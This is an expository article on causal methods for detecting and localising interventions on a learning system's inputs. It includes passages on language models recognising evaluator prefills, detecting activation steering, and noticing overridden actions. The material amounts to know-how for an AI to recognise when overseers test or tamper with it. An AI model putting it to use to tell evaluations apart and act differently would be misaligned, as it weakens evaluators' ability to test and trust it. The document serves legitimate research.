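# Could a learning system infer when and where its operators intervene on its inputs?

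## Interventions, regimes and the two questions

In the study of cause and effect, an intervention is an outside change to how one or more variables get their values. Operators of learning systems (programs that learn their behaviour from data) often intervene on their inputs. For example, an engineer feeds a controller an invented sensor value to see how it responds, or a tester blanks out part of a document before a language model reads it. A system with enough data might learn to recognise these input interventions, because an altered input can break regularities that hold in ordinary data.

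Recognising interventions involves two separate tasks. Detection means determining whether an intervention occurred, which is the "when" question. Localisation means identifying which target it changed, which is the "where" question. A target is a variable, or a part of the input, that the intervention changes directly. A learner can detect an intervention without localising it, as when a batch of readings is plainly odd but nothing shows which gauge is responsible. Control engineers make the same distinction for machinery, between fault detection and fault isolation.

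A current example is the prefill, text that evaluators write into a language model's side of a conversation so that the model continues from words it never produced. Prefills are useful, according to *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), because they put a model into a rare state that evaluators would otherwise have to elicit. The paper examines whether models can distinguish inserted or edited text from their own past output.

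### One factor per variable

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and no loops. A variable's mechanism is the rule, possibly random, that sets its value from its direct causes. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, writes each mechanism as a function of the direct causes and a noise term. If the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values, is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes.

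Take a heating plant with three temperature gauges: A at the boiler, B on the main pipe and C at a distant radiator. Each reading is a deviation from its normal value, and for now the gauges are exact. Write N(0,1) for the normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1; the second number is always the variance. Then

- A ~ N(0,1)
- B = A + noise
- C = B + noise

where each noise is a fresh draw from N(0,1). The variances of the three readings come to 1, 2 and 3. The graph is A → B → C, and the joint distribution is

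p(a, b, c) = p(a) × p(b | a) × p(c | b),

where the three factors are N(0,1), N(a,1) and N(b,1). Boiler and radiator temperatures are correlated, but only by way of the pipe, so anyone who knows B learns nothing more about C from A.

One could also start at the radiator and write p(c) × p(b | c) × p(a | b), which describes the plant's ordinary data just as well. Ni uses a chain of this form to show that, with normal noise, the same distribution fits A → B → C, the reversed chain, and a graph in which B drives both A and C. More data from ordinary running will never distinguish these three graphs, but the causal order starts to matter when somebody intervenes.

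### What an intervention changes

A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes. Operators who force the pipe to a random temperature replace the factor p(b | a) with one that does not depend on a. A soft intervention alters the variable's mechanism but may leave it dependent on its causes. A half-closed valve might turn N(a,1) into N(0.5a, 1.75), so that the pipe's temperature still depends on the boiler's, but half as strongly and with more noise. Both kinds of intervention leave p(a) and p(c | b) unchanged. Hard interventions are also called "perfect", and soft ones "imperfect" or "mechanism change" (*When Selection Meets Intervention*, 2025).

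An intervention can be hard or soft regardless of whether its target is known. *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* (Squires, Wang and Uhler, 2019) gives two examples from genetics. A chemical that completely blocks a few unknown genes is a hard intervention with unknown targets. Injecting a cell with extra messenger RNA from one chosen gene has a known target but is a soft intervention, because the cell continues to regulate that gene.

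An intervention leaves the mechanisms outside its target fixed, but the values there can still shift. Suppose operators draw the pipe temperature from N(0,1), independently of the boiler. The variance at the radiator falls from 3 to 2, although the radiator still adds the same noise to the pipe temperature. Only one factor changes in the causal product. In the product that starts from the radiator, all three change: C has a new variance, B has a new relation to C, and A no longer depends on B. Most methods for localisation exploit the fact that so few causal factors change, though some interventions don't fit this pattern as well.

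Some authors reserve the word "intervention" for the hard kind. Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, apply it to any external perturbation. This wider sense suits inputs better, since operators may adjust a reading as well as replace it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, focus on "local" interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone. A constant function gives a hard intervention, and adding 2 degrees to every reading gives a shift. They also count masking, in which an agent loses one of its inputs, as an intervention.

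### Regimes, and a measure of evidence

A regime is a set of data produced under the same intervention, or under none, in which case the data are observational. Statisticians often label each regime, and *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) treats this label as a parameter that specifies which joint distribution, known or unknown, is operating. Squires and colleagues add the label to the causal graph as an extra node with arrows to the intervention's targets. Detecting an intervention then means inferring the label, and locating it means inferring where the arrows point. In the formal problem in *Identifying biological perturbation targets through causal differential networks* (2024), the learner has one observational and one interventional data set and must find every variable whose probability distribution given its direct causes differs between them.

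The formal statement implicitly assumes that whatever the operators left alone carries over unchanged. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) argues that anyone who transfers information from one regime to another must justify this assumption. If scale builds up in the heating plant's pipes between the first batch of data and the second, this ageing has the same statistical form as a soft intervention on B. A learner could detect the change and locate it correctly but wrongly attribute it to an operator.

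The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of two distributions P and Q is the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) over samples x from P. It measures, in nats, the average evidence per sample that the data come from P and not from Q. If it is zero, no amount of data can distinguish the two. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value. Below, P is the regime with the intervention and Q is the plant's ordinary running.

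### Three ways to intervene on the pipe

Consider three versions of an intervention on B.

1. Operators set the real pipe temperature to a draw from N(0,2), independent of A, and C follows it.
2. Operators do the same, but draw from N(0,1).
3. Operators replace only the displayed reading of B with a draw from N(0,2), independent of everything else, while the real B goes on driving C.

In version 1, the relation between boiler and pipe breaks, and so does the relation between boiler and radiator, which ran through the pipe. The relation between pipe and radiator is unchanged. Each gauge looks normal on its own because the three variances are still 1, 2 and 3. Version 2 breaks the same relations, but it also shows up on single gauges, since the variance of B falls from 2 to 1 and that of C from 3 to 2. In version 3, the displayed B loses its relation to both neighbours. Boiler and radiator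 stay correlated as before, through a pipe temperature that no gauge now shows.

| | Correlation of A and B | Correlation of B and C | Correlation of A and C | KL divergence from ordinary running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary running | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Version 1: real B, N(0,2) | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.65 nats |
| Version 2: real B, N(0,1) | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.50 nats |
| Version 3: displayed B only | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 2.31 nats |

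Faking the gauge (version 3) therefore leaves over three times as much evidence per sample as heating the pipe (version 1). In version 1 the only anomaly is that B does not depend on A, which provides 0.65 nats per sample. Version 3 has that anomaly too, and the radiator also does not respond to the displayed pipe temperature, which adds 1.65 nats. For a learner who knows both distributions, ten samples of version 1 typically give odds of about 690 to 1 in favour of an intervention, while three samples of version 3 give about 1,000 to 1. This advantage depends on the operators choosing the replacement value carelessly. A choice that took A and C into account would leave less evidence.

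### Changing the world and changing the reading

Version 3 is the typical input intervention. Operators who edit a data stream act on the last link between the world and the system, and the pipe gets no warmer because somebody typed a new number onto its display. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, calls errors from noisy measurements "fundamentally different" from those caused by "noisy agitators", meaning disturbances of the quantity itself. Blom, Klimovskaia and colleagues (2018), in *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery*, illustrate the difference with exercise, burned calories and weight loss. Burned calories cause weight loss, but a mistake in estimating the calories has no effect on anyone's weight. In their graphs no arrow ever leaves a reading. (A controller that acts on its readings is an exception of a kind, since its own actions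 can carry a false reading out into the world.)

The graph for version 3 needs a fourth variable, the displayed temperature B′, with an arrow from the real temperature B. In that graph, the operators have changed only the factor for B′ given B. But the learner sees only A, B′ and C. If it treats B′ as the real temperature and fits the chain A → B′ → C, the factors for B′ and C both appear to have changed, and it may report two targets instead of one.

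The real pipe temperature causes the trouble, because it affects both the display and the radiator and the learner never observes it. Such an unobserved variable, which affects two or more observed ones, is called a hidden common cause. Readings of one unseen world routinely have such causes. For example, the readings of a camera and a microphone in the same room are correlated because both depend on what happens there, though neither affects the other. So the learner can no longer safely use the product of one factor per visible variable, which assumed independent noise terms. Similarly, *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) points out that the equations that generate the true variables usually fail for the measured ones.

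Even modest random errors in gauges that nobody has tampered with can mislead a learner. Blom and colleagues analyzed a three-variable chain like the plant's, with random error only in the middle reading. With 100 samples, and with error making up more than about 30% of that reading's variance, a standard causal discovery procedure would reverse the arrow between the middle and last variables. A learner can therefore have a wrong model of the plant's normal operation before any operator intervenes.

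Hidden causes also impose constraints that a learner can check. Ni describes four readings of a single hidden source, each with its own independent noise. The readings all depend on one another, but the covariance of readings 1 and 2 times that of 3 and 4 must equal the covariance of 1 and 3 times that of 2 and 4. If operators replace reading 1 with an unrelated draw, its covariances with the other three drop to zero, while the covariances among those three stay the same. A learner can use this pattern, which points to reading 1, without reconstructing the source.

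### Overridden actions and altered activations

Operators can also intervene after a system has chosen an action. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose executed action may differ from the one specified by their policy (the rule for choosing actions). Their model adds a function that gives the probability of each executed action, given the policy and the current state. *Discovering Agents* (2022) draws the possibly overridden action as a separate variable between the agent's decision and the state that follows. An override is an intervention on the agent's outputs, and its inputs remain truthful because it observes the state that the executed action produced.

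Activation steering changes a model's internal activations while the model runs, usually by adding a vector. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), the vector is the difference between the activations for prompts about a concept and those for neutral prompts, and a multiplier sets its strength. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that language models can sometimes detect these additions. Steering can leave the input text unaltered, so the evidence has to come from inside the model. A prefill counts as an input because the model receives it as text to read, even though it has the form of a past action by the model.

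### Sorted data, unsorted data and a single episode

The same intervention can be easy or nearly impossible to find, depending on how the data arrive.

Biologists usually have sorted data, with one batch from untreated cells and another from treated ones. The learner knows which batch is which, so only the treatment's targets are unknown. Mooij and colleagues point out that one can compare the batches as two samples, or pool them and test whether the batch label is related to the measurements. Detection is then routine, and the effort goes into localisation, which is mostly done by testing which factors stayed the same.

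Unsorted data come without labels, as a pool or a stream, so the learner has to infer the regimes as well as the targets. In a live stream, each extra sample it waits for also delays its answer. Mixing regimes can also dilute correlations. If a tenth of the plant's records come from version 1, the overall correlation between boiler and pipe is 0.64 instead of 0.71, and a learner that has never seen clean records could easily mistake 0.64 for the plant's normal correlation.

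The hardest case is a single episode, such as one set of readings or one conversation, with no second batch to compare it with. The learner must then rely on what it already knows about ordinary inputs. One sample of version 3 typically favours an intervention by about 10 to 1. If operators fake the gauge once in a thousand episodes, the odds after that sample are still about 100 to 1 that they did not fake it. A long conversation can hold far more evidence than three temperatures, which is one reason the problem looks different for language models than for heating plants.

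## Finding the changed variable by checking what stayed the same

A learner has its best chance of localising an intervention when its data are sorted, meaning that it knows which batch comes from which regime. Even then, localisation is still an active research problem. In *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) study a version in which the unknown interventions may be soft and may have several targets at once. We assume for now that samples are plentiful and that the measured variables have no hidden common causes.

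### The invariance principle

Because an intervention leaves the mechanisms outside its targets fixed, a variable i that the operators did not target has the same distribution given its direct causes in both regimes:

p_int(x_i | direct causes of i) = p_obs(x_i | direct causes of i)

Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data*, call this invariance "a fundamental property of causal graphical models".

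The condition "given its direct causes" keeps a learner from flagging variables that changed only because their causes did. In version 2 of the heating plant, the intervention on the pipe also narrows the spread of the radiator's readings, so a learner that compared each gauge only with its own history would flag both. Given the pipe temperature b, however, the radiator still follows N(b,1), as before.

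Untargeted variables can even move more than the targets. In *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), Rahman, Lee and colleagues simulated ten-variable systems in which shifts built up along the arrows. In roughly 60% of trials, some untargeted variable moved further than some true target. Methods that ranked variables by how far each had moved found the full set of targets in only 14% of trials.

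The principle is therefore sound, but applying it directly requires knowing which variables are the direct causes, and a learner without the causal graph lacks that information.

### Trying every conditioning set

Squires and colleagues get around this by trying every possibility. A conditioning set S is any set of other variables whose values the learner takes as given, including the empty set. Their estimator counts a variable as a target if its conditional distribution changed for every conditioning set:

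Î = { i : p_int(x_i | x_S) ≠ p_obs(x_i | x_S) for every S that does not contain i }

One of the conditioning sets tried is always the set of i's direct causes. If the operators left i alone, its distribution given those causes doesn't change, so i is excluded from the estimated targets. With enough data, the estimated set therefore contains no untargeted variables. It can omit a target, though, if the target's conditional distribution stays the same under some conditioning set. Squires and colleagues rule this out with an assumption called direct I-faithfulness (the I stands for the intervention targets), under which the estimated set equals the true one.

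In normally distributed data, the learner makes each comparison by regressing x_i on the variables in S, once per regime, and testing whether the coefficients, intercept and residual variance agree. The bigger problem is the number of comparisons. Each of p variables has 2^(p−1) possible conditioning sets, which is 4 per variable in the plant but 524,288 per variable in a system of 20, so practical algorithms avoid the full search.

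The plant is small enough to check by hand. The table lists the conditions under which each gauge's distribution stayed the same.

| Gauge | Unchanged in version 1 | Unchanged in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (boiler) | on its own | on its own |
| B (pipe) | on its own; given C | never |
| C (radiator) | on its own; given B; given A and B | given B; given A and B |

In version 2, only B changed under all four conditioning sets, so the estimator returns B, which is correct.

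However, the estimator needs more data than detection does, because it has to detect a change in every comparison, including the faintest. For B in version 2, the faintest change is in the comparison given C, which supplies about 0.06 nats per sample, compared with 0.50 for the regime as a whole. A learner that knows the distributions involved typically needs about 9 samples to reach odds of 100 to 1 that something happened, and about 76 to reach the same odds for that one comparison. With too little data, the estimator will tend to leave targets out, because it drops a variable if even one test fails to detect a change.

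### Unknown targets and the causal graph

A learner that doesn't know the targets may learn less about the graph than one that does. *Causal Network Learning from Multiple Interventions of Unknown Manipulated Targets* (He and Geng, 2016) gives a simple example with two variables and a hard intervention on one of them. If the learner knows that x1 was the target, and x1 and x2 are still dependent afterwards, the arrow must run from x1 to x2, because the intervention would have cut an arrow into x1. If the learner doesn't know the target, the same dependence fits x2 → x1 with x2 as the target equally well.

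He and Geng's example uses only the dependence within the intervention batch. Squires and colleagues compare that batch with ordinary data, which changes the answer. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) describes which graphs remain indistinguishable even when the targets are known. Squires and colleagues prove that, under direct I-faithfulness, exactly the same graphs remain indistinguishable when the targets are unknown.

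In Version 2, ordinary data fit three graphs equally well: A → B → C, the reversed chain, and the fork A ← B → C. The estimator has established that B, the pipe, was the only target. In both the fork and the reversed chain, the boiler (A) responds to the pipe, so narrowing the pipe's range would have cut the boiler's variance from 1 to 0.75. The variance stayed at 1, which leaves only A → B → C. The fork could still be right if the operators also altered the boiler by exactly the amount that restored its variance to 1. Direct I-faithfulness is in effect the assumption that such coincidences don't happen.

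### A counterexample

Some interventions do produce the coincidence. Squires and colleagues give one with two variables, and its numbers are those of the half-closed valve. Two accounts fit the data:

- The boiler heats the pipe, and the operators targeted the pipe. A follows N(0,1) throughout, while B given A goes from N(a,1) to N(0.5a,1.75).
- The pipe heats the boiler, and the operators targeted the boiler. B follows N(0,2) throughout, while A given B goes from N(0.5b,0.5) to N(0.25b,0.875).

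Both accounts give variances of 1 and 2 in each regime, and a covariance that falls from 1 to 0.5. They give the same probabilities throughout, so no amount of data from these two regimes can distinguish them. The learner can still detect that something changed, because the regimes differ by 0.22 nats per sample.

The assumption fails here because the pipe's own distribution stays at N(0,2), so the change doesn't show up when we condition on nothing. Squires and colleagues conclude that any method for unknown targets needs the assumption. A learner that knew the pipe was the target could do without it. That learner could rule out that the pipe heats the boiler, because a change to the pipe alone would then have left the boiler's distribution given the pipe the same, and that distribution changed.

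How restrictive these assumptions are depends on who intervenes. Squires and colleagues point out that, in linear models with normal noise, the parameter settings that violate their assumptions have measure zero, so an intervention with randomly chosen strengths would almost never hit one. In the valve example, a violation requires the extra noise to bring the variance to exactly 1.75. This is reassuring for drugs and gene edits, since nothing makes them preserve a variable's marginal distribution, but much less reassuring for input interventions. An engineer who wants a plausible fake reading may copy one that the same gauge produced last month. Over many samples, this reproduces the gauge's ordinary distribution, which always violates the assumptions.

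### More evidence, but no location

Version 1 of the plant has the same flaw, because the operators' draws match the pipe's ordinary distribution. As the table above shows, each of the three gauges has at least one conditioning set under which nothing changed (the empty set works for all three), so the estimator returns no target.

Yet version 1, where the estimator cannot localise the intervention, is easier to detect than version 2, where it finds the pipe. Version 1 differs from ordinary running by 0.65 nats per sample, and version 2 by 0.50. The amount of evidence that something happened is therefore a poor guide to whether a learner can work out where.

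An operator can make the changed variable hard to identify by nearly matching the ordinary distribution. Suppose the replacement temperatures come from N(0,1.9) instead of N(0,2). Direct I-faithfulness now holds, and with unlimited data the estimator returns B. But its weakest comparison supplies only about 0.0004 nats per sample, so it needs more than 12,000 samples to reach odds of 100 to 1. Detecting the intervention at those odds still takes only about 8.

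One could try to make version 1 work by preferring the explanation with the fewest targets. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (2025) gives two reasons for such a preference. Without some limit on the number of changes, every variable could count as a root cause. Also, under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, changes in a distribution come from changes to only a few mechanisms. In version 2 this preference selects the right graph, since A → B → C needs one target, the fork two and the reversed chain three. In version 1 the three graphs tie because each needs only one target, namely the pipe for the true chain and the boiler for the other two.

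### What changes if the learner knows the graph

Now give the learner the graph A → B → C in advance, along with the plant's ordinary mechanisms. It no longer has to try every conditioning set, only the direct causes, so it has three questions to ask about version 1:

1. Does the boiler still follow N(0,1)? Yes.
2. Given the boiler temperature a, does the pipe still follow N(a,1)? No, it follows N(0,2) whatever a is.
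3. Given the pipe temperature b, does the radiator still follow N(b,1)? Yes.

The target is the pipe. The estimator failed because the marginal distribution of B did not change, but a learner that has the graph does not need to check that distribution.

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) show in *Why did the distribution change?* that, when the graph is known, the KL divergence between two regimes is the sum of one term per mechanism, and a mechanism that did not change contributes zero. For the pipe in version 1, the divergence of N(0,2) from N(a,1) is ½(1 + a² − ln 2). The average of a² is 1, so the term averages ½(2 − ln 2), or 0.65 nats. The other two terms are zero, so all the evidence that an intervention happened is also evidence about where it happened.

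The number of comparisons avoided grows quickly with the size of the system. According to *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), the number of possible marginal and conditional shifts is exponential in the number of variables, and the causal graph reduces the set worth considering. The plant needs 3 comparisons instead of 12, while a system of 20 variables needs 20 instead of about 10 million.

Localisation is therefore much easier for a learner that has a good model of its world before anyone intervenes. It can learn this model from earlier observations. For example, if it had already seen version 2, which settles the direction of both arrows, it could use the resulting graph to localise version 1.

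*Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions* (Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues, 2019) applied a rougher form of this idea in a learner that was still learning the causal graph. The learner first modelled each variable's mechanism from ordinary data. After an intervention, it guessed that the target was the variable whose predictions had worsened most. This guess was right 95% of the time with three variables and 71% with eight.

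### What happens if the graph is wrong

The same arithmetic shows how a wrong model misleads. The evidence, in nats per sample, divides among the three mechanisms as follows under each graph that fits the plant's ordinary data:

| Graph the learner believes | Version 1: A, B, C | Version 2: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C (true) | 0, 0.65, 0 | 0, 0.50, 0 |
| C → B → A | 0.65, 0, 0 | 0.40, 0.06, 0.04 |
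| A ← B → C | 0.65, 0, 0 | 0.40, 0.10, 0 |

In version 2, a learner with the wrong graph at least has evidence of a problem, because it has to infer that several mechanisms changed at once. In version 1 it has no such evidence, since it finds one changed mechanism and two intact ones, just as a learner with the true graph does, and it attributes the change to the boiler with equal confidence.

Errors in the graph can also change how many targets a learner reports. Rahman and colleagues analyse a three-variable system with two targets. A graph with too few links forces the learner to conclude that all three variables changed, whereas one with too many allows an explanation with a single target. In their simulations, missing links did more harm than surplus ones. With the true graph, their method recovered the complete set of targets in 84% to 88% of cases. Adding 50% spurious links left recovery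 at 84%, but deleting half the true links lowered it to 76%.

Knowledge of the graph matters in practice too. Lohse, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *PRIM*, tested two localisation methods on simulated data, first with the true graph and then with one estimated from the data by a standard procedure. Both did substantially worse with the estimated graph. The paper's own method is a neural network trained on a large variety of simulated causal models, and it isn't given the graph. On systems like those in its training, it beat even the methods that had the true graph, though it also receives at least one variable known to be behaving abnormally. A useful prior model can therefore come from experience of many systems and the ways they typically fail, without a single correct graph. However, Lohse and colleagues report that the network can be less accurate when its prior is poorly matched to the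 system.

### Hidden common causes and faked readings

All of this assumed that there were no hidden common causes. Rahman and colleagues show how one can make the check fail even when the graph is known. Suppose X affects Y, and an unobserved U affects both. In ordinary data, X helps predict Y both because it affects Y and because it carries information about U. If operators change the mechanism of X, that information changes, so the distribution of Y given X changes even though they did not intervene on Y. A learner that checks each mechanism may then report both X and Y as targets when only X was.

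Sometimes the data can still show that Y was a target too. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1. In the ordinary regime, X and Y are both 1 in 80% of samples, while under the intervention X is 1 and Y is 0 in 70%. If Y's mechanism were unchanged, at least 80% of the possible hidden states would have to yield Y = 1 when X = 1, and at least 70% would have to yield Y = 0 when X = 1. These add up to 150%, which is impossible, so the operators must have changed Y's mechanism as well. Rahman and colleagues take this test from the theory of instrumental variables. A total of 100% or less would not show whether Y's mechanism had changed.

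Faked readings have hidden common causes almost by definition, but they don't affect other variables. Faking one gauge therefore cannot disturb the others, and any group of untouched gauges keeps its joint distribution. A learner that knows the operators only alter displays can look for the smallest set of gauges whose removal makes the rest look normal. In version 3, where operators faked the display of B, setting B aside leaves A and C with their usual correlation of 0.58. Setting aside A or C instead leaves a pair whose correlation has dropped to zero. The learner can conclude that B is the fake without a causal graph, even though B's own distribution is unchanged.

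The same rule gives the wrong answer for version 1. B and C keep their usual relation while A is unrelated to either, so applying the rule leads to the boiler gauge. If operators had replaced the boiler's display with independent draws from N(0,1), the three gauges would have produced the same data as in version 1. Knowing that the boiler heats the pipe and the pipe heats the radiator doesn't help distinguish these two cases. The learner also has to know whether its operators have access to the pipes or only to the displays.

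## Algorithms that find targets, and how accurate they are

Trying every conditioning set works for three gauges but not for thirty, and checking only the direct causes requires a causal graph that the learner may not have. Most practical algorithms therefore estimate the graph and the targets together. These algorithms make quite different assumptions about what the operators did, so one that works well on drug experiments may be useless for detecting a faked reading.

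### Regimes as extra variables

Joint Causal Inference (JCI), the framework of Mooij and colleagues, turns the search for targets into an ordinary causal discovery problem. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the learner

1. stacks all its batches into one table,
2. adds a column for each intervention regime, with 1 in the rows from that regime and 0 elsewhere, and
3. runs a causal discovery algorithm on the whole table, with a rule that no arrow may point from a measured variable to a regime column.

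The output is a graph of the measured variables and the regimes, in which an arrow from a regime to a variable marks that variable as a target. In version 2 of the heating plant, where operators set the real pipe temperature to a draw from N(0,1), the learner adds one column, R, which records the regime. R is independent of the boiler, and independent of the radiator given the pipe. It depends on the pipe whatever else the learner conditions on, so the only arrow from R goes to the pipe. These tests are equivalent to the invariance checks of the previous section, because R is independent of a variable given some others exactly when that variable's conditional distribution given those others is the same in both regimes.

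JCI works with many discovery algorithms, including some that allow hidden common causes. Its weakness is that it treats regime columns like any other variable. Squires and colleagues built a version of JCI on their own search method and found that this version performed poorly in all their simulations. When a test missed a real effect of an intervention, the resulting errors in the targets tended to keep the search from reaching the true graph.

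Chen and colleagues train a new model for each JCI table. Their method samples many graphs that fit the table, estimates each graph's parameters from the data, and generates an artificial dataset from each graph. The true graph behind each artificial dataset is known, so the method can use these datasets to train one classifier to recognise which variables are linked and another to orient the links. It then applies both to the original table. Because the training examples resemble the original data, this should reduce the problem that PRIM's network had with a poorly matched prior. Chen and colleagues report that the method found targets more accurately than earlier ones on standard benchmark networks with discrete variables. The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and if the sampled graphs are all wrong in the same way, the classifiers will be trained on misleading examples.

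### Searching over orderings

Squires and colleagues' main algorithm, UT-IGSP, searches over orderings of the variables. Any ordering gives a graph for the ordinary data: draw an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if the two remain dependent given everything else that comes before the later one. The algorithm then checks each variable once per regime, given its direct causes in that graph, and counts it as a target if its distribution changed. The score to minimise is

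score = number of arrows + number of targets, summed over regimes

For version 2 of the plant, the three graphs that fit the ordinary data score as follows:

| Ordering | Graph | Arrows | Targets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | C → B → A | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B, A, C | A ← B → C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A, B, C | A → B → C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The search starts from any ordering and reverses arrows. Whenever it reaches a graph with a lower score, it continues from there. It can reverse an arrow only if the two variables it connects have the same direct causes, apart from the arrow itself. From the reversed chain, two reversals lead to the true graph, and the score falls from 5 to 4 to 3.

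The method is fast because each graph needs only one check per variable and regime. Squires and colleagues report average running times below one second for 20 variables and about 20 seconds for 100. They prove that with unlimited data the search finds the right targets, under a somewhat stronger faithfulness assumption than the one in the previous section. The learner must also be told which batch is observational, and there must be no hidden common causes.

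### A switch for each variable and regime

DCDI, the method of Brouillard and colleagues, replaces the search over orderings with gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. One network models each variable's ordinary mechanism, and further networks model what the mechanism might have become in each regime. A switch R_kj selects between them. If it is 0, variable j keeps its ordinary mechanism in regime k, and if it is 1, j gets a new one:

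p_k(x) = product over j of p_j(x_j | causes)^(1 − R_kj) × p_j^(k)(x_j | causes)^(R_kj)

The learner looks for the graph G and the set of targets I that maximise

score(G, I) = Σ_k E_k[ln p_k(x)] − λ|G| − λ_R|I|

The first term is the best fit the networks can achieve, measured as an average log-probability in each regime. |G| is the number of arrows, and λ is the penalty on each arrow. |I| is the number of switches set to 1, and λ_R is the penalty on each of those. Turning on a switch can never make the fit worse, because the new network could always copy the ordinary one, so the second penalty is necessary.

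In version 2, with the true graph and normal mechanisms, turning on the pipe's switch improves the first term by about 0.2 nats, while turning on the boiler's or radiator's switch does not improve it. With unlimited data, any positive λ_R below about 0.2 therefore gives the right answer. With limited data, a spare network can also fit random noise, so λ_R has to be large enough to cancel the gain from fitting noise but small enough that real targets are still detected.

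Brouillard and colleagues prove that, for small enough positive penalties, the highest-scoring solution has exactly the true targets. Its graph is one that the interventions cannot distinguish from the true graph. The theorem assumes that

- the networks can represent the true distributions,
- a faithfulness assumption holds,
- the modelled densities are strictly positive and the true ones have finite entropy,
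- there are no hidden common causes, and
- the learner knows which batch is observational.

The theorem is about the maximum of the score, which the algorithm may not reach. Gradient descent cannot flip a switch from 0 to 1, so DCDI learns a probability for each switch and each arrow, with a constraint that rules out loops. The probabilities typically end up close to 0 or 1, but the solution may be only a local maximum.

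*Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (Xu, Taeb and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact search for the best solution in a narrower class of systems, those with linear mechanisms, normal noise and hard interventions. Its score has the same three parts as DCDI's: fit, arrows and targets. For each variable and each candidate set of direct causes, the algorithm considers every pattern of regimes in which operators might have targeted that variable. For each pattern, it uses simple formulas to fit one regression to all the untargeted regimes and a separate variance to each targeted one. It keeps the best pattern. An integer program, which optimises over yes-or-no choices, then picks the set of causes for each variable that gives the best total score without loops in the graph.

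On synthetic data, this method found and proved the best possible score in 126 of 180 fits, compared with 34 for a more direct formulation of the same problem. One fit took 57 seconds with this method, while the direct version reached its one-hour time limit.

However, a certificate guarantees only that no other solution scores better. In version 1 of the plant, the true chain and the reversed chain tie with one target each, so the algorithm could certify either.

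### Comparing precision matrices

An algorithm can find intervention targets without learning most of the causal graph. CITE and PreDITEr, two algorithms by Varici and colleagues (2021 and 2022), do this by comparing precision matrices, the inverses of covariance matrices, as Yang, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2023) explain in *Learning Unknown Intervention Targets in Structural Causal Models from Heterogeneous Data*. In normally distributed data, an entry in a precision matrix is zero when the two variables are independent given all the others.

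Suppose operators loosen a valve in the plant, which doubles the variance of the noise at the pipe from 1 to 2 and changes nothing else. The precision matrix changes like this:

| | A (boiler) | B (pipe) | C (radiator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 → 1.5 | −1 → −0.5 | 0 |
| B | −1 → −0.5 | 2 → 1.5 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The radiator's readings become more variable, but none of its entries change, so a single comparison rules it out. The entries that do change involve the pipe, which is the target, and the boiler, which is its direct cause. To tell these two apart, the learner repeats the comparison on smaller sets of variables. The boiler's precision on its own is 1 in both regimes, which rules it out too. The pipe's own entry changes in every set: from 1/2 to 1/3 alone, from 1 to 1/2 with the boiler, and from 3/2 to 4/3 with the radiator.

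Both algorithms depend on linear relations, and CITE also requires that there be no hidden common causes. PreDITEr allows such causes as long as the intervention does not affect them. In Yang and colleagues' tests on nonlinear systems of 11 variables, PreDITEr made an average of almost 30,000 comparisons.

### Recovering the noise that changed

Yang and colleagues propose a different method, LIT ("locating intervention targets"). It covers only soft interventions that change the distribution of a variable's noise but not the rule that combines the noise with the direct causes. The loosened valve is one example. LIT does not cover hard interventions, nor does it cover a replaced reading, because the display then stops responding to the real temperature.

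LIT first recovers the noise terms whose distributions changed. It pairs samples with regime labels, shuffles some of the labels, and trains a network to recognise which pairs are genuine. The network can succeed only by using features that differ between regimes. Under certain conditions, these features are the changed noise terms, in an unknown order and possibly on a stretched scale. One condition is that the noise terms can in principle be computed from the measured variables, as in any linear system without loops or hidden causes. Another is that there are more regimes than targets, so locating 10 targets requires at least 11 regimes.

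LIT then matches each noise term to a variable. In the valve example, it has recovered one noise term, N. The boiler is independent of N, so it is not a target. The pipe and the radiator both depend on N, but the radiator is independent of N given the boiler and pipe temperatures. The pipe still depends on N given the boiler and radiator temperatures, so the noise must have entered at the pipe.

Yang and colleagues prove that this matching finds exactly the true targets if there are no hidden common causes, LIT has recovered the noise correctly, and a version of faithfulness holds. The number of tests grows at most in proportion to the number of targets times the square of the number of variables.

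### What remains with hidden common causes

When there are hidden common causes, LIT guarantees only that its list contains every measured target. The list may also include variables that the operators never touched.

Jaber and colleagues (2020) had already obtained a similar result for soft interventions. Their algorithm, as Yang and colleagues describe it, compares pairs of regimes and returns a superset of the variables whose mechanisms differ between them. If there are no hidden common causes, the set is exact. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the available implementation handles only small systems of discrete variables.

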